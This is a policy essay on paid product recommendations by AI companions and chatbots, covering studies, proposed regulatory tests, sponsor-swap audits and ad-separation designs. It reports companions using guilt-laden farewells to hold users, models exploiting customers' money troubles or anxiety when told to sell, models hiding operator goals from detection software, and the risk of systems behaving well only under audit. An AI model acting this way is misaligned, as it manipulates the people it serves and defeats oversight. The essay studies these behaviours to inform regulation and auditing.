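Julian De Freitas, a marketing scholar at Harvard Business School, and colleagues have found in experiments that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness about as much as talking to another person does. Users would not want to lose that benefit.

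In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Users often do this before closing the app, so the operator knows when it is about to lose their attention. The apps often replied by appealing to guilt or hinting that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting longer, mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

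The people in those experiments had no long history with the chatbot and were mostly reacting to a line of text it wrote. The results show that an emotional appeal can change what people do within minutes, as Replika's blurred selfie was meant to, but not that the same appeal works better after a year with the chatbot.

Interviews give a better idea of longer relationships. Participants interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their companions tried to deepen the relationship. One woman's companion wrote an essay about a topic they had been discussing and ended it with thanks to "my human partner". When she asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and the romance began. Another woman had decided to delete her companion after her exam, but said their farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything".

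The interviews were about starting and ending relationships, so they offer no direct evidence about sales, though a companion that can turn a friendship into a romance with one line at the end of an essay could plausibly sell the same user a box of tea. People who agree to talk about a difficult break-up with a chatbot may also be more attached than most users.

There doesn't seem to be any published study that measures what people buy, or say they would buy, after forming a relationship with a chatbot. The field is growing quickly, so one may already exist or appear soon. Some users do spend heavily on companions, like the husband whose virtual girlfriend cost him $10,000. But he was paying for the companion itself, and someone who does that won't necessarily buy other products it recommends.

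### Whether a betrayed user stops buying

Attachment could also make people harder to sell to. Someone who wouldn't mind learning that a stranger was paid to recommend a tea might be furious to learn it about a friend. If users react this way to their companions, a paid recommendation could lose the operator a subscriber and the tea company a customer, so operators would have their own reason to avoid making one.

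Boerman and van Reijmersdal cite an experiment in which a notice reading "Contains advertising!" made children dislike the advertising in a YouTube video. The children then trusted the YouTuber less, felt less connected to him during the video, and were less inclined to buy the product. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells from AI companions made people more likely to say they would leave the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or controlling. An operator that pushes too hard may therefore prolong a conversation by a few minutes but lose the user.

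But users can only feel betrayed if they find out. Most of the readers who were openly persuaded in the book experiment noticed no bias, and an operator that hides its deals well may never face users' anger. Users who do find out will also be hurt. A widow who stops trusting the companion she talked to every night becomes harder to sell to, but she also loses that companionship.

It is also unclear whom an attached user would blame. The users who missed GPT-4o were angry with OpenAI, not with the model. A man who discovers the tea deal might likewise decide that greedy executives made his companion do it, and he could complain to the operator but still believe the companion. The Dutch children's apparent tolerance of Knol's deal and the *Oprah* result are more consistent with this pattern than with a sense of betrayal.

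Anger among attentive users may therefore restrain operators that sell clumsily, but it is a poor substitute for a rule when the selling is subtle.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test both possibilities together. They would recruit adults who don't use companions and randomly assign them to one of two chatbots built on the same model. The first, a companion with a name and a personality, would ask about their day and remember the answers. The second would use a neutral voice and help with practical matters such as recipes and spreadsheets. Everyone would spend about the same time chatting.

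*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how long this would take. In the study, 110 people who already had companions used a new, generic chatbot, and by the third week they saw it much as they saw their own companions. People new to companions may warm to one more slowly, so four weeks would be a reasonable minimum. Experiments of this length are practical. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks, with some discussing personal topics and others impersonal ones. The researchers measured loneliness and dependence but not shopping.

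At the end, everyone would get $20 and the same sponsored offer, in the same words. They could buy the sponsored product, buy a better one at the same price, or keep the money. With real money, the study wouldn't have to rely on what people say they would do, and including a better product would show whether attachment led them to choose badly.

Researchers would have to fix the wording of the pitch in advance. If each chatbot wrote its own, the companion might sell more simply because it learns far more about its user than a recipe helper does. Tailoring was the only kind of promotion clearly linked to sales in the book experiment. An advantage from knowing more would still matter to lawmakers, but the remedy might be to limit the use of what people confide, as Utah does for therapy chatbots, rather than to ban companions from making paid recommendations.

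Weeks of emotional conversation might change people's mood or make them more trusting, even if they don't become attached to the companion. To separate these effects from attachment, the experiment could also split the companion group, with half getting the offer from their companion and half from a chatbot they had never used. If the companion sold more, attachment would be the most likely explanation.

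The researchers should also label half of the offers as paid, to see whether labels work less well on people who are attached. Afterwards they would tell everyone about the payment and make a second offer a week later. Attached users would buy less than the neutral group if they felt betrayed, but would go on buying if they had forgiven the companion.

The experiment would be large but affordable. If 40% of the neutral group bought the sponsored product, researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 50%. They would need roughly 3,000 people in all to test whether a label reduced purchases by 10 percentage points less among attached users. They would also have to include everyone they had assigned in the analysis, even those who dropped out. People who disliked their companion would be more likely to drop out, and excluding them would make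 companions look more persuasive than they are.

A clear result would affect the choice between rules. If the companion sold no more than the stranger, supporters of a special rule could still argue, as Figueroa does, that selling in a setting of care is wrong in itself, but not that attachment makes people easier to exploit. If the companion sold much more even with a label, a government defending a ban in court would have some of the evidence it now lacks.

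A four-week study can't reproduce a bond of several years, and an ethics board would probably exclude people in crisis, who may be the easiest to sell to. Finding no effect would therefore be less conclusive than finding a large one. Operators could study longer relationships more easily than academics, since they already have users who have talked to the same companion for years and could randomly choose which of them receive an offer from it. But operators have little reason to publish results that would support a ban.

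## Whether a ban could be defined and policed

A ban on paid recommendations requires a rule that operators can follow and a way for regulators to catch those who break it. The television rules met both needs easily, since officials could usually apply them from a recording.

### Three tests and seven cases

Lawmakers could borrow any of three tests. A speaker test, taken from the policy on host-selling, would bar a companion from promoting any product in its own voice. A tied-product test, taken from the rule on program-length commercials, would bar it from promoting products associated with its character. The financial-connection test in Markey's bill would bar recommendations affected by financial ties between the seller and the companion's operator or developer.

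| Case | Speaker test | Tied-product test | Financial-connection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks which white-noise machine to buy, and the companion names one without any payment | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| The companion recommends a machine and gives an affiliate link | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on whether the commission must have changed the advice |
| A labelled mattress advertisement appears below the reply | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
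| A toy-robot character, licensed from the toy's maker, tells a child to buy the toy | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| The companion urges the user to upgrade to its premium plan | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear, because the operator is the seller |
| The companion praises a supplement because its training data was full of the maker's marketing | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A character made by a user promotes its maker's shop | Forbidden | Forbidden if the goods relate to the character | Unclear, because the maker may not count as an operator |

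The speaker test forbids too much. A companion could not recommend a white-noise machine to the man who asks for one, even though nobody had paid for the recommendation. The television policy avoids this problem because it covers only commercials, and a station knows which 30 seconds an advertiser bought. Lawmakers could limit the speaker test to paid promotion, but they would then need a financial-connection test to decide what counts as paid.

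Operators could also try to get around a speaker test by changing the chatbot's wording. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT used the first person ("my pick") in 79% of the answers in which it recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini. A court would have to decide whether a companion that avoids the first person when recommending a product is still speaking as itself.

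The tied-product test forbids too little. Tea, face cream and mattresses have nothing to do with most companions' characters, so most companions could recommend them freely. The toy robot couldn't recommend its own toy but could recommend any cereal that didn't have the robot on the box. However, this test handles the premium plan better than the financial-connection test does, because the plan gives the user more of the character.

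None of the three would stop a toy company from licensing the robot. A child who talks to it for an hour a day will probably want the toy even if the robot never recommends it, just as children who watched He-Man wanted the toy castle.

The financial-connection test gets the most cases right. Its main gaps are the operator's own sales and characters made by users. Markey's bill defines a deployer as anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot, which might include someone who publishes a character on a companion platform. But that person would then be both deployer and seller, and the clause is about a connection between the two, so it may not apply.

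Lawmakers could fill both gaps by extending the test to anyone who creates or configures a character, and by adding a short rule that a companion may not ask for money for itself or its maker. I'd exempt marketing in the training data unless someone paid the developer to include it. Without such a payment, the operator has earned nothing from the resulting bias and may not know about it.

### What a transcript can prove

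A broadcast is public and the same for every viewer, and the station logs its commercials. A chat takes place on one person's phone, where the model writes each reply for that person and may answer the same question differently the next time.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of its search results) 117 real shopping questions, three times each. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, on average only 18% of the products it named appeared in both answers. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Still, a screenshot of a companion recommending a tea shows only that it did so once, and a regulator who asks the same question and gets a different tea hasn't disproved the complaint.

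Regulators would also have to test the app that people use. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions to ChatGPT's website and, moments later, to the version OpenAI provides for software developers, each pair of answers had on average 12% of their cited websites in common.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. They first recorded which option a model preferred, then instructed it in the system prompt to push the other one. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

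The researchers then trained software to distinguish sales pitches that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary ones. The best version was right 83% of the time when given both the customer's message and the reply. That accuracy is less useful if exploitation is rare. Suppose 5% of 10,000 pitches are exploitative and the software is equally accurate on both kinds. It would correctly flag 415 pitches and wrongly flag 1,615, so about four in five flags would be wrong.

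Telling whether the operator was behind a pitch was even harder. When the operator had told the model to hide its goal, the software did little better than guessing, and two human readers got 56% and 66% of a small sample right. Training the software on examples of hidden goals raised its score on commercial models from 53 to 84, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But an operator could invent a way of hiding its goal that the software hasn't seen.

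Investigators can use transcripts to decide where to look, but proof of payment has to come from the operator's records. Jiang and colleagues propose that platforms require operators to register their commercial goals. An operator with a secret deal wouldn't register it, but an investigator who found the contract could prove the failure to register without interpreting any chats.

### Who should answer for a breach

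The company that operates the companion app is the obvious one to hold responsible for violations, since it writes the system prompt and usually signs the deals. The FCC holds stations responsible for commercials that their suppliers insert, and the same approach would stop an operator from shifting blame to the developer of its model. The operator could require the developer to promise by contract that it has sold no influence over the model's training, and could recover its losses if that promise was false. The developer should also be directly responsible for any deals it makes itself.

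Markey's bill doesn't bind the tea company, which seems a mistake because the company knows about the deal and may be easier to find than the owner of a small app. General consumer law might still apply to the company.

Characters made by users are harder to police. A platform with millions of them can't review each one before it goes live, so if a character promotes its maker's own shop, the maker should be held responsible first. The platform should also be responsible if it takes a share of the sales or ignores complaints. It might invoke Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for most of what their users post, but courts haven't settled whether that law covers words written by the platform's own model.

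The Reason Foundation proposed a defence in Washington for operators that act in good faith, for example by disclosing that the chatbot is AI and following a suicide protocol. A similar defence could protect a platform that checks its characters for shop links and promptly removes any that break the rules. It shouldn't cover the platform's own sponsorship deals, because those are usually deliberate.

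### Which records to keep

An operator would need to keep:

- contracts and payments that connect it to any seller whose products the chatbot might recommend, including commission rates and shareholdings;
- every version of the system prompt and the sponsorship settings, with the dates when each was live;
- a list of any training material that a seller paid to include;
- a count of how often the chatbot recommended each product, and whether its seller had a deal at the time;
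- the results of the operator's own tests for steering.

The dates matter because prompts and published policies change quickly. OpenAI changed its rules on ChatGPT ads four times between March and August 2026, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). Someone investigating a complaint from April would need the rules that applied then.

The list leaves out the chats themselves. They would be useful evidence, but keeping them would create the kind of permanent archive of people's confessions that privacy campaigners feared when Character.AI's stored chats came up for sale. Markey's version of the Youth AI Privacy Act would let operators use a minor's messages only to produce replies and to find or fix risks of harm. Checking for paid recommendations would probably qualify as looking for harm, and counting products would rarely require anyone to read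 a conversation.

Operators can falsify records, so regulators would also need help from insiders. The bill bars companies from punishing people who report violations. This protection may do more than any audit to expose a secret training deal, because the engineer who added the training examples knows about it and almost nobody outside the company could find out.

### An audit that swaps the sponsor

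Regulators could also test an operator's claim that payment doesn't affect its companion's advice. Suppose a companion can recommend two similar herbal teas, A and B. The operator sets up a test version in which A's maker is the sponsor in half the conversations, chosen at random, and B's maker is the sponsor in the other half. Software posing as users sends the same opening messages in both halves. If payment has no influence, the companion should recommend A about equally often in each.

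Qiu and Mei define commercial influence similarly, as the change in the probability of a recommendation compared with the same model without any commercial intervention. The swap measures something slightly different, since sponsoring B may also make the model less likely to recommend A. A third group of conversations with no sponsor would separate the two effects.

The number of conversations depends on how small an effect the auditors want to detect. If p₁ is the share of conversations in which the companion recommends A when B is the sponsor, and p₂ is the share when A is, each half needs roughly:

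n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise from 20% to 25%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,100 conversations in each half.

| Sponsorship raises recommendations from 20% to | Conversations needed in each half |
|---|---|
| 40% | 80 |
| 30% | 290 |
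| 25% | 1,100 |
| 22% | 6,500 |
| 21% | 25,600 |
| 20.5% | 101,000 |

Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed to detect it. A test could detect steering as strong as the open persuasion in the book experiment within a few dozen conversations. Detecting a rise of one percentage point would take more than 50,000 in total. At a guess of five cents per conversation, that would cost only about $2,600. Small effects can be worth finding, because a one-point rise across a million product conversations a month would mean 10,000 extra recommendations.

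The number of sponsors is a bigger problem. OpenAI has reported more than 100,000 advertisers. If auditors tested 100 of them separately, they would expect about five false alarms even if the company were honest. A stricter threshold would fix this, but each half of the test would then need about 2,600 conversations instead of 1,100. Auditors could instead rotate many sponsors through one test, which would take fewer conversations but could miss a single favoured sponsor.

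Auditors can also get the measurement badly wrong. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight-booking tests, they at first gave their grading model the chatbots' hidden reasoning as well as the replies. The reasoning contained the words "Sponsoring Partners", so the grader counted the sponsorship as disclosed. This produced a concealment rate of 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. GPT-4o also recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of their trials, whereas the original results implied about 71%. The difference probably arose because OpenAI had updated the model without changing its name. An operator's lawyers would look for these weaknesses, so auditors should save every reply, record the date and model version, and publish their code.

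### What the audit would miss

Suppose a companion recommends its sponsor's tea 20% of the time, but 60% of the time when the user is in distress. If 2% of conversations involve distress, the overall rate rises only to 20.8%, and an ordinary audit would need about 40,000 conversations in each half of its comparison to detect the difference. If the auditors scripted conversations with distressed users, a few dozen would be enough.

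Jiang and colleagues show how to write such scripts. They paired messages that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". When told to sell, the nine open-weight models used the customer's situation as leverage more often, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when money was tight than when it wasn't. The increase was 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. Of all 15 models, 12 targeted distress or money trouble, while GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever followed the instruction to sell.

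Customers who said they had nobody to talk to fared no worse than those with friends and family. This is mildly reassuring for lonely users, but the finding comes from single replies by customer service chatbots. When the chatbots did exploit loneliness, they most often offered to be the one the customer could rely on, which is roughly what a companion offers every day.

A test account also lacks a real user's history. Software can't easily imitate a widow who has talked to the same companion for a year, and the companion might sell to her in ways it wouldn't use with a stranger.

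An audit that only swaps one brand for another would miss payments that promote a whole category of product. Qiu and Mei give the example of supplement makers who pay a chatbot to blame tiredness on a lack of vitamins when the user's habits are more likely the cause. The companion could recommend every brand equally often and still never suggest going to bed earlier. To detect this, auditors would need to compare its answers with those from the group with no sponsor.

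Auditors cannot swap the sponsor of a model that a developer has already trained. They could change only the brand's name, as *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) did. It found that GPT-4o tended to judge the same advertisement more relevant when it carried the name of a large, famous retailer than when it carried the name of most of the other retailers tested. Nothing suggests that the retailer had paid for this, so a name swap can reveal favouritism without showing whether money caused it.

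An operator might also recognise the test and behave well until it ended. Volkswagen did this for years with software that detected emissions tests and cut its diesel cars' pollution during them. Regulators could reduce the risk by adding unannounced tests on ordinary accounts to the official audit.

### Real audits and regulators' plans

Nobody appears to have published a sponsor-swap audit of a publicly available companion. Outsiders have mostly studied visible advertisements. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* describes a test in which the search agency SE Ranking entered 50,006 commercial prompts and recorded the advertisements and cited sources. It found 1,159 advertisers, and the financial site BestMoney accounted for almost 14% of the advertisements. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026)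 examines who sees advertisements on the free and cheaper plans. Neither kind of study can show whether a payment changed the answer above the advertisement.

SE Ranking also bought its own advertisements, which suggests that an auditor could run a swap without the operator's help. The auditor could choose a product that ChatGPT already recommends occasionally, advertise it in randomly chosen weeks, and compare how often ChatGPT's answers mention it in weeks with and without the campaign. This would directly test OpenAI's promise to keep ChatGPT's answers independent of advertising. It wouldn't reveal private deals, because the auditor could buy only what OpenAI sells openly.

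The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring audits. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It was the first AI chatbot to fall under the law (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, by the law firm Slaughter and May. It will then have to pay for a yearly independent audit, publish a database of its advertisements, and give approved researchers access to data.

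The act doesn't specifically require a sponsor swap, though an auditor could ask for one when checking how OpenAI handles risks to consumers. The database would help less with hidden payments, since OpenAI decides what to enter.

These duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI had just over 20 million worldwide, so the best-known companion apps are probably too small for the audits. No American regulator appears to have announced a plan to audit chatbots for paid steering. The FTC could impose outside checks on a small app after catching it, as it has in privacy settlements. Those settlements require an independent assessment every two years for 20 years, which is longer than most companion apps seem likely to last.

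## How an assistant can be built to keep payment out of its advice

Newspapers have long kept the people who sell advertising separate from the people who write the news. A chatbot's operator can similarly keep sellers' payments, and any information about them, away from the software that writes the replies. This takes several barriers, because payment can influence the replies at several points between the model's training and the user's screen.

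ChatGPT is the best example because OpenAI has described its advertising system in some detail. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so a companion would need stricter versions of some of the barriers between payment and advice.

### Before the chatbot answers

When the man who sleeps badly asks which white-noise machine to buy, the model's training has already shaped the reply he will get. The developer can keep payment out of that training by refusing money for training material. This would stop the paid examples that outsiders have almost no chance of finding, and the developer would lose only the income from such deals. The unpaid marketing that fills much of the web would remain in the training data, and a dishonest developer could take the money anyway.

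Advertising revenue can also influence advice in a less obvious way, through the developer's own testing. Companies often try two versions of a product on different users and keep the one that does better. If they count advertising revenue in that comparison, they may end up with a model that brings up purchases slightly more often, even though no seller paid for that and nobody intended it. At August's rate of $1 billion a year, a version that raised ChatGPT's advertising revenue by 1% would have been worth $10 million a year. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model tuned to earn advertising money. To prevent this, the developer has to keep advertising results out of decisions about which model to train and release. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, which would rule out choosing models for their advertising revenue if the company applies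 that standard to its own testing.

Many chatbots look up products while they answer. An operator can keep sponsorship from affecting this search by withholding information about who advertises or pays commission, but it then gives up the chance to favour the products that earn it most. Qiu and Mei record that Perplexity ranks its product listings by algorithm and doesn't let advertisers pay to appear among them.

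A search that doesn't use payment data can still favour merchants who pay if it ranks them by something correlated with payment. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, merchants paid it a fee on purchases made inside ChatGPT. OpenAI said it didn't favour products that offered this. But when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. That probably made buying easier, but it also helped the merchants who paid OpenAI.

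The next barrier is a system prompt with no sponsor's instructions and no list of sponsors. Leaving out the list matters because some models in the flight-booking tests recommended the sponsor more often when told to put the customer first. A model with no information about who is paying can't deliberately favour them. The barrier costs nothing to build, but anyone with access to the prompt can quickly undo it.

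Advertisers' words can also reach the model through users. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can't see the ads a user gets unless the user shares one by selecting "Ask ChatGPT". That conversation can then inform later chats if the user has allowed ChatGPT to refer to past ones. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence the answers, but an advertiser could try to write an ad that sways the model as well as the reader.

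Withholding information about advertisements from the assistant also has a drawback for users. ChatGPT might tell the man that a supplement won't help him sleep while an advertisement for that supplement appears below its answer. It couldn't warn him about the advertisement because it wouldn't have access to it.

### Choosing the advertisement

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT picks an advertisement. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses both to find possible matches. A language model trained for this job nominates candidates. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that this model interprets what the user wants over several turns. Filters apply the targeting and policy rules and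 control each campaign's budget. An auction then determines the winning advertisement and its price.

The auction weighs bids by relevance, and the runner-up's offer sets the price. In the textbook version, a mattress company that bids $5 a click with a relevance score of 0.4 gets 2.0 points. A maker of white-noise machines that bids $3 with a score of 0.8 gets 2.4 and wins. It pays $2.50 a click (2.0 ÷ 0.8), just enough to match the mattress company's score. Both bids are realistic, since OpenAI suggests starting bids of $3 to $5 a click.

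The most cautious design would start this process only after the answer was finished, so that no advertisement could affect the answer. ChatGPT doesn't seem to work this way. AI Beat (2026), summarising an analysis of the data ChatGPT sends to the browser, reports that advertisements arrive in the same stream as the answer, between pieces of its text. OpenAI relies instead on keeping the systems separate. EconoTimes reports that the advertising services, models and code are distinct from those that generate replies.

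If the model is completely separated from the advertising, it doesn't matter whether the answer is finished before the advertising auction begins, because the model can't react to an advertisement it can't see. But it would be easier to prove that the answer came first than that the separation was complete. The operator could store a digital fingerprint of each finished answer before the auction began, and an auditor could later confirm that the answer hadn't changed. Some users would leave before the advertisement loaded, though probably not many, since people take time to read.

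Neither design would detect a model that had learned to write answers that attract advertisements. The fingerprint would only show that the answer was written before the advertisement was added.

### A slot and a voice of its own

Putting ads in a separate slot lets users see where the advice ends, and giving them a separate voice keeps the chatbot from doing the selling. The separate voice is the closest match to the television policy. Together, these measures prevent a companion from telling a tired man that it has been worrying about him and then trying to sell him tea. The operator loses whatever extra revenue ads in the persona's voice would have earned.

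ChatGPT already shows advertisements in their own labelled slot. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) also let the company remove an advertisement that imitates ChatGPT's appearance or voice closely enough to mislead users.

However, the advertising voice is becoming less separate from the assistant's. EconoTimes reports that another model writes a neutral introduction for each placement. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now change advertisers' headlines and translate their text to make advertisements more relevant. OpenAI's software therefore writes some of the sales copy, though not in ChatGPT's replies. The Sponsored Agents that OpenAI began testing in September go further, because they converse with users. Users are unlikely to befriend a labelled agent that talks only about mattresses, but it can use all the persuasive tactics that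 worked in the book experiment.

A companion's advertising would have to be kept separate from the character's name, face and voice as well as its messages. Otherwise the character could avoid mentioning a product in the chat but still appear in an advertisement for it below. The companion also shouldn't be told when an advertisement is on the screen, because it could then suggest that the user look at it.

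### Conversations with no advertisements

Keeping advertisements out of sensitive conversations protects people when they may be easier to sell to. The operator loses some revenue, and its software has to judge what each conversation is about. NYU Stern's critique raises the question of how a language model could do that reliably across billions of personal questions. The software will make mistakes, and a filter that caught 95% of a million sensitive conversations would let advertisements into 50,000.

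OpenAI's policy of 20 November 2026 is clearer than the version Snyder criticised. It bars advertisements when a user shows unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, such as an exclusive attachment to it, or when a real person is vulnerable because of grief, loneliness, relationship trouble or serious money problems. A passing mention doesn't necessarily count. The man's bad nights are harder to classify than they were in January, because the policy refers to a "sensitive health condition", and a few weeks of poor sleep may not be one.

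Many people use companion apps because they are lonely, and the apps encourage attachment. An operator that honestly applied OpenAI's rule would have to keep advertisements out of a large share of its conversations, possibly most, and would struggle to fund a free service through advertising.

### A wall around the memory

A companion's memory makes it valuable to an advertiser. If the advertising system had no access to that memory, it could not use what a user confided one day to choose an advertisement later. The advertisements would be less relevant, so they would presumably earn less.

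ChatGPT lets users limit how their chats are used to choose advertisements, but it doesn't fully separate the two. With personalisation on, OpenAI can draw on past chats and saved memories. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that if users decline, selection still uses the current topic and a few details such as general location and device type. Personalised advertisements weren't initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and temporary chats have no advertisements. Less information passes in the other direction, since clicking on or hiding an advertisement doesn't add anything to ChatGPT's memory.

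Markey asked in January whether a conversation during a crisis could inform advertisements later. OpenAI states on its help page that advertisers never receive sensitive information, but this doesn't settle whether OpenAI's own system may use that information to choose advertisements.

Turning personalisation off would also restrict ad targeting much less in a companion. With it off, OpenAI still matches advertisements to the current chat thread, which is reasonable when someone opens a new thread for each task. But many people talk to a companion in one endless thread, so "the current thread" could include everything they have told it for a year. Companions would need a narrower limit, such as matching advertisements only to the user's last message, or not using the conversation at all.

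### What OpenAI promised, and what has changed

OpenAI's January 2026 principles covered independent answers, labels and the exclusions for minors and sensitive topics. The company also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and always give users a way to avoid advertisements, and it said it didn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

OpenAI hasn't openly dropped any of these promises, but the system around them has grown:

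- In February, OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant one first. The help page now lists advertisers' bids alongside relevance.
- In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced a self-service system and payment by the click, which rewards OpenAI for advertisements that get a response.
- The January exclusion covered "sensitive or regulated topics like health". The help page now refers to "personal health", and approved American advertisers can promote dietary supplements and personal loans.
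- The first test included only people who had logged in. Logged-out users can now see advertisements too.
- In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers were using those two firms' software to bid for space in ChatGPT.

The fourth change weakens the protection for children. OpenAI withholds advertisements from accounts that it identifies as belonging to minors, but a 12-year-old who hasn't logged in has no account to identify. The company says that advertisements for logged-out users are suitable for all audiences, but that doesn't keep children from seeing them.

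Most of these changes are mild individually, and the November policy is stricter about loneliness than anything OpenAI published in January. But they all happened within ten months, and most add advertisers or places to advertise. The promise about answers will come under more pressure as the business grows.

Outsiders can check some of the promises much more easily than others:

| OpenAI's commitment | What an outsider can check |
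|---|---|
| Advertisements are labelled and separate | Nearly all of it, by using ChatGPT and looking |
| Users can avoid advertisements | All of it. The free option without them has lower limits and no image generation |
| No advertisements for minors | Whether an account with a stated age under 18 gets any, but not how often age prediction fails |
| No advertisements in sensitive conversations | Whether they appear in scripted chats, but not the error rate across real ones |
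| Advertisers don't get users' conversations | What advertisers see in their own reports, and some of what the browser sends and receives |
| Advertisements don't influence answers | Whether buying an advertisement changes answers, but not private deals or the effects of training |
| No optimising for time spent | Almost nothing, because it depends on internal targets |

The browser analysis is a good example of what an outsider can do. AI Beat reports that the pictures in advertisements come from OpenAI's servers, not the merchants', so a merchant wouldn't learn from a picture loading that someone was looking at its advertisement. But OpenAI does learn when a click leads to a sale, EconoTimes notes, through tools such as a tracking pixel that advertisers use to measure their campaigns.

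*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI is also working with two outside measurement firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, on pilot evaluations of where ads appear. The firms usually reassure brands that their ads aren't next to something unpleasant. Nobody has hired them to check whether advertisers influence ChatGPT's advice, such as whether a mattress company changes what it says about sleep.

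### Companies that refuse advertisements

Anthropic explained its refusal in a February 2026 post called *Claude is a space to think*. In one of the post's examples, a user has trouble sleeping. An assistant with no advertisers would explore possible causes, such as stress or habits. An assistant funded by advertising would also have reason to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something.

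Anthropic also objected to advertisements shown outside the answer. It argued that they would give the company a reason to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they come back, even though the most useful conversation may be a short one. It added that many conversations with Claude are personal or need concentration, so advertisements would feel out of place. Qiu and Mei note that the commitment also rules out product placements the user didn't ask for.

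The refusal also suits Anthropic's business, although that doesn't make the company's argument wrong. Anthropic's income comes from subscriptions and contracts with other businesses, so it gave up less than a company with a billion free users would have, and it made the refusal the subject of a Super Bowl campaign. A complete refusal is easier to check than a promise of separation, because a single sponsored link would break it. But a secret training deal would be just as hard to find at Anthropic as at OpenAI.

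A company that funds its companion entirely through subscriptions has no outside sponsors, so it needs no advertising auction and no system to keep one separate from the companion's advice. But the operator still gains from users' attachment, and the companion can still try to sell them subscriptions, as Replika's did with blurred selfies.

### A legal duty of loyalty

All of these barriers restrict particular ways that money can influence advice. A duty of loyalty would instead require the operator to put the user's interests ahead of its own, regardless of how it is paid.

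The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies that collect personal data and invite people's trust should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed this into a duty of loyalty, which would bar a company that people trust with their data from using the data, or designing its products, in ways that conflict with their best interests. Senator Brian Schatz's Data Care Act, first introduced in 2018, would have created such a duty, but Congress has never passed it. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre and colleagues applied the idea to AI systems that advise people. They proposed that developers build in loyalty from the start and that users be able to tell whose interests a system serves.

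Human agents already have such a duty. A consultant helped investors buy a hotel in Monte Carlo and took €10 million from the seller without properly telling them. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the money belonged to the investors. If AI companions owed the same duty, the tired man could claim the tea company's payments.

Courts won't necessarily read that duty into a relationship. In August 2025 the same court considered car dealers who had arranged loans for their customers and taken commission from the lenders. It held that the dealers owed the customers no duty of loyalty, because everyone was pursuing their own interests in an ordinary sale. One customer still won under a consumer credit law, partly because the commission was 55% of the total cost of his loan. A companion's operator would argue that it is like the dealers. The user could reply that a companion, unlike a car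 dealer, tells customers it misses them. A court might not accept that reply, so a legislature that wanted the duty would be wise to write it into law.

Unlike a ban on payment, a duty of loyalty would cover the operator's own sales, attempts to make users feel guilty for ending a conversation, and advice that favours a whole category of product. But the duty would be vague. A judge would have to decide whether a premium plan was in a lonely man's best interests, and operators couldn't be sure in advance what the judge would decide.

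In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen doubted that a company that depends on targeted advertising could be loyal to its users at all, since its directors also owe duties to its shareholders. Supporters of a duty of loyalty reply that a company must obey the law before it pursues profit, as private hospitals do. That is true, but a duty that constantly conflicts with the company's main source of income would need a well-funded enforcer.

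### What happened to financial advice

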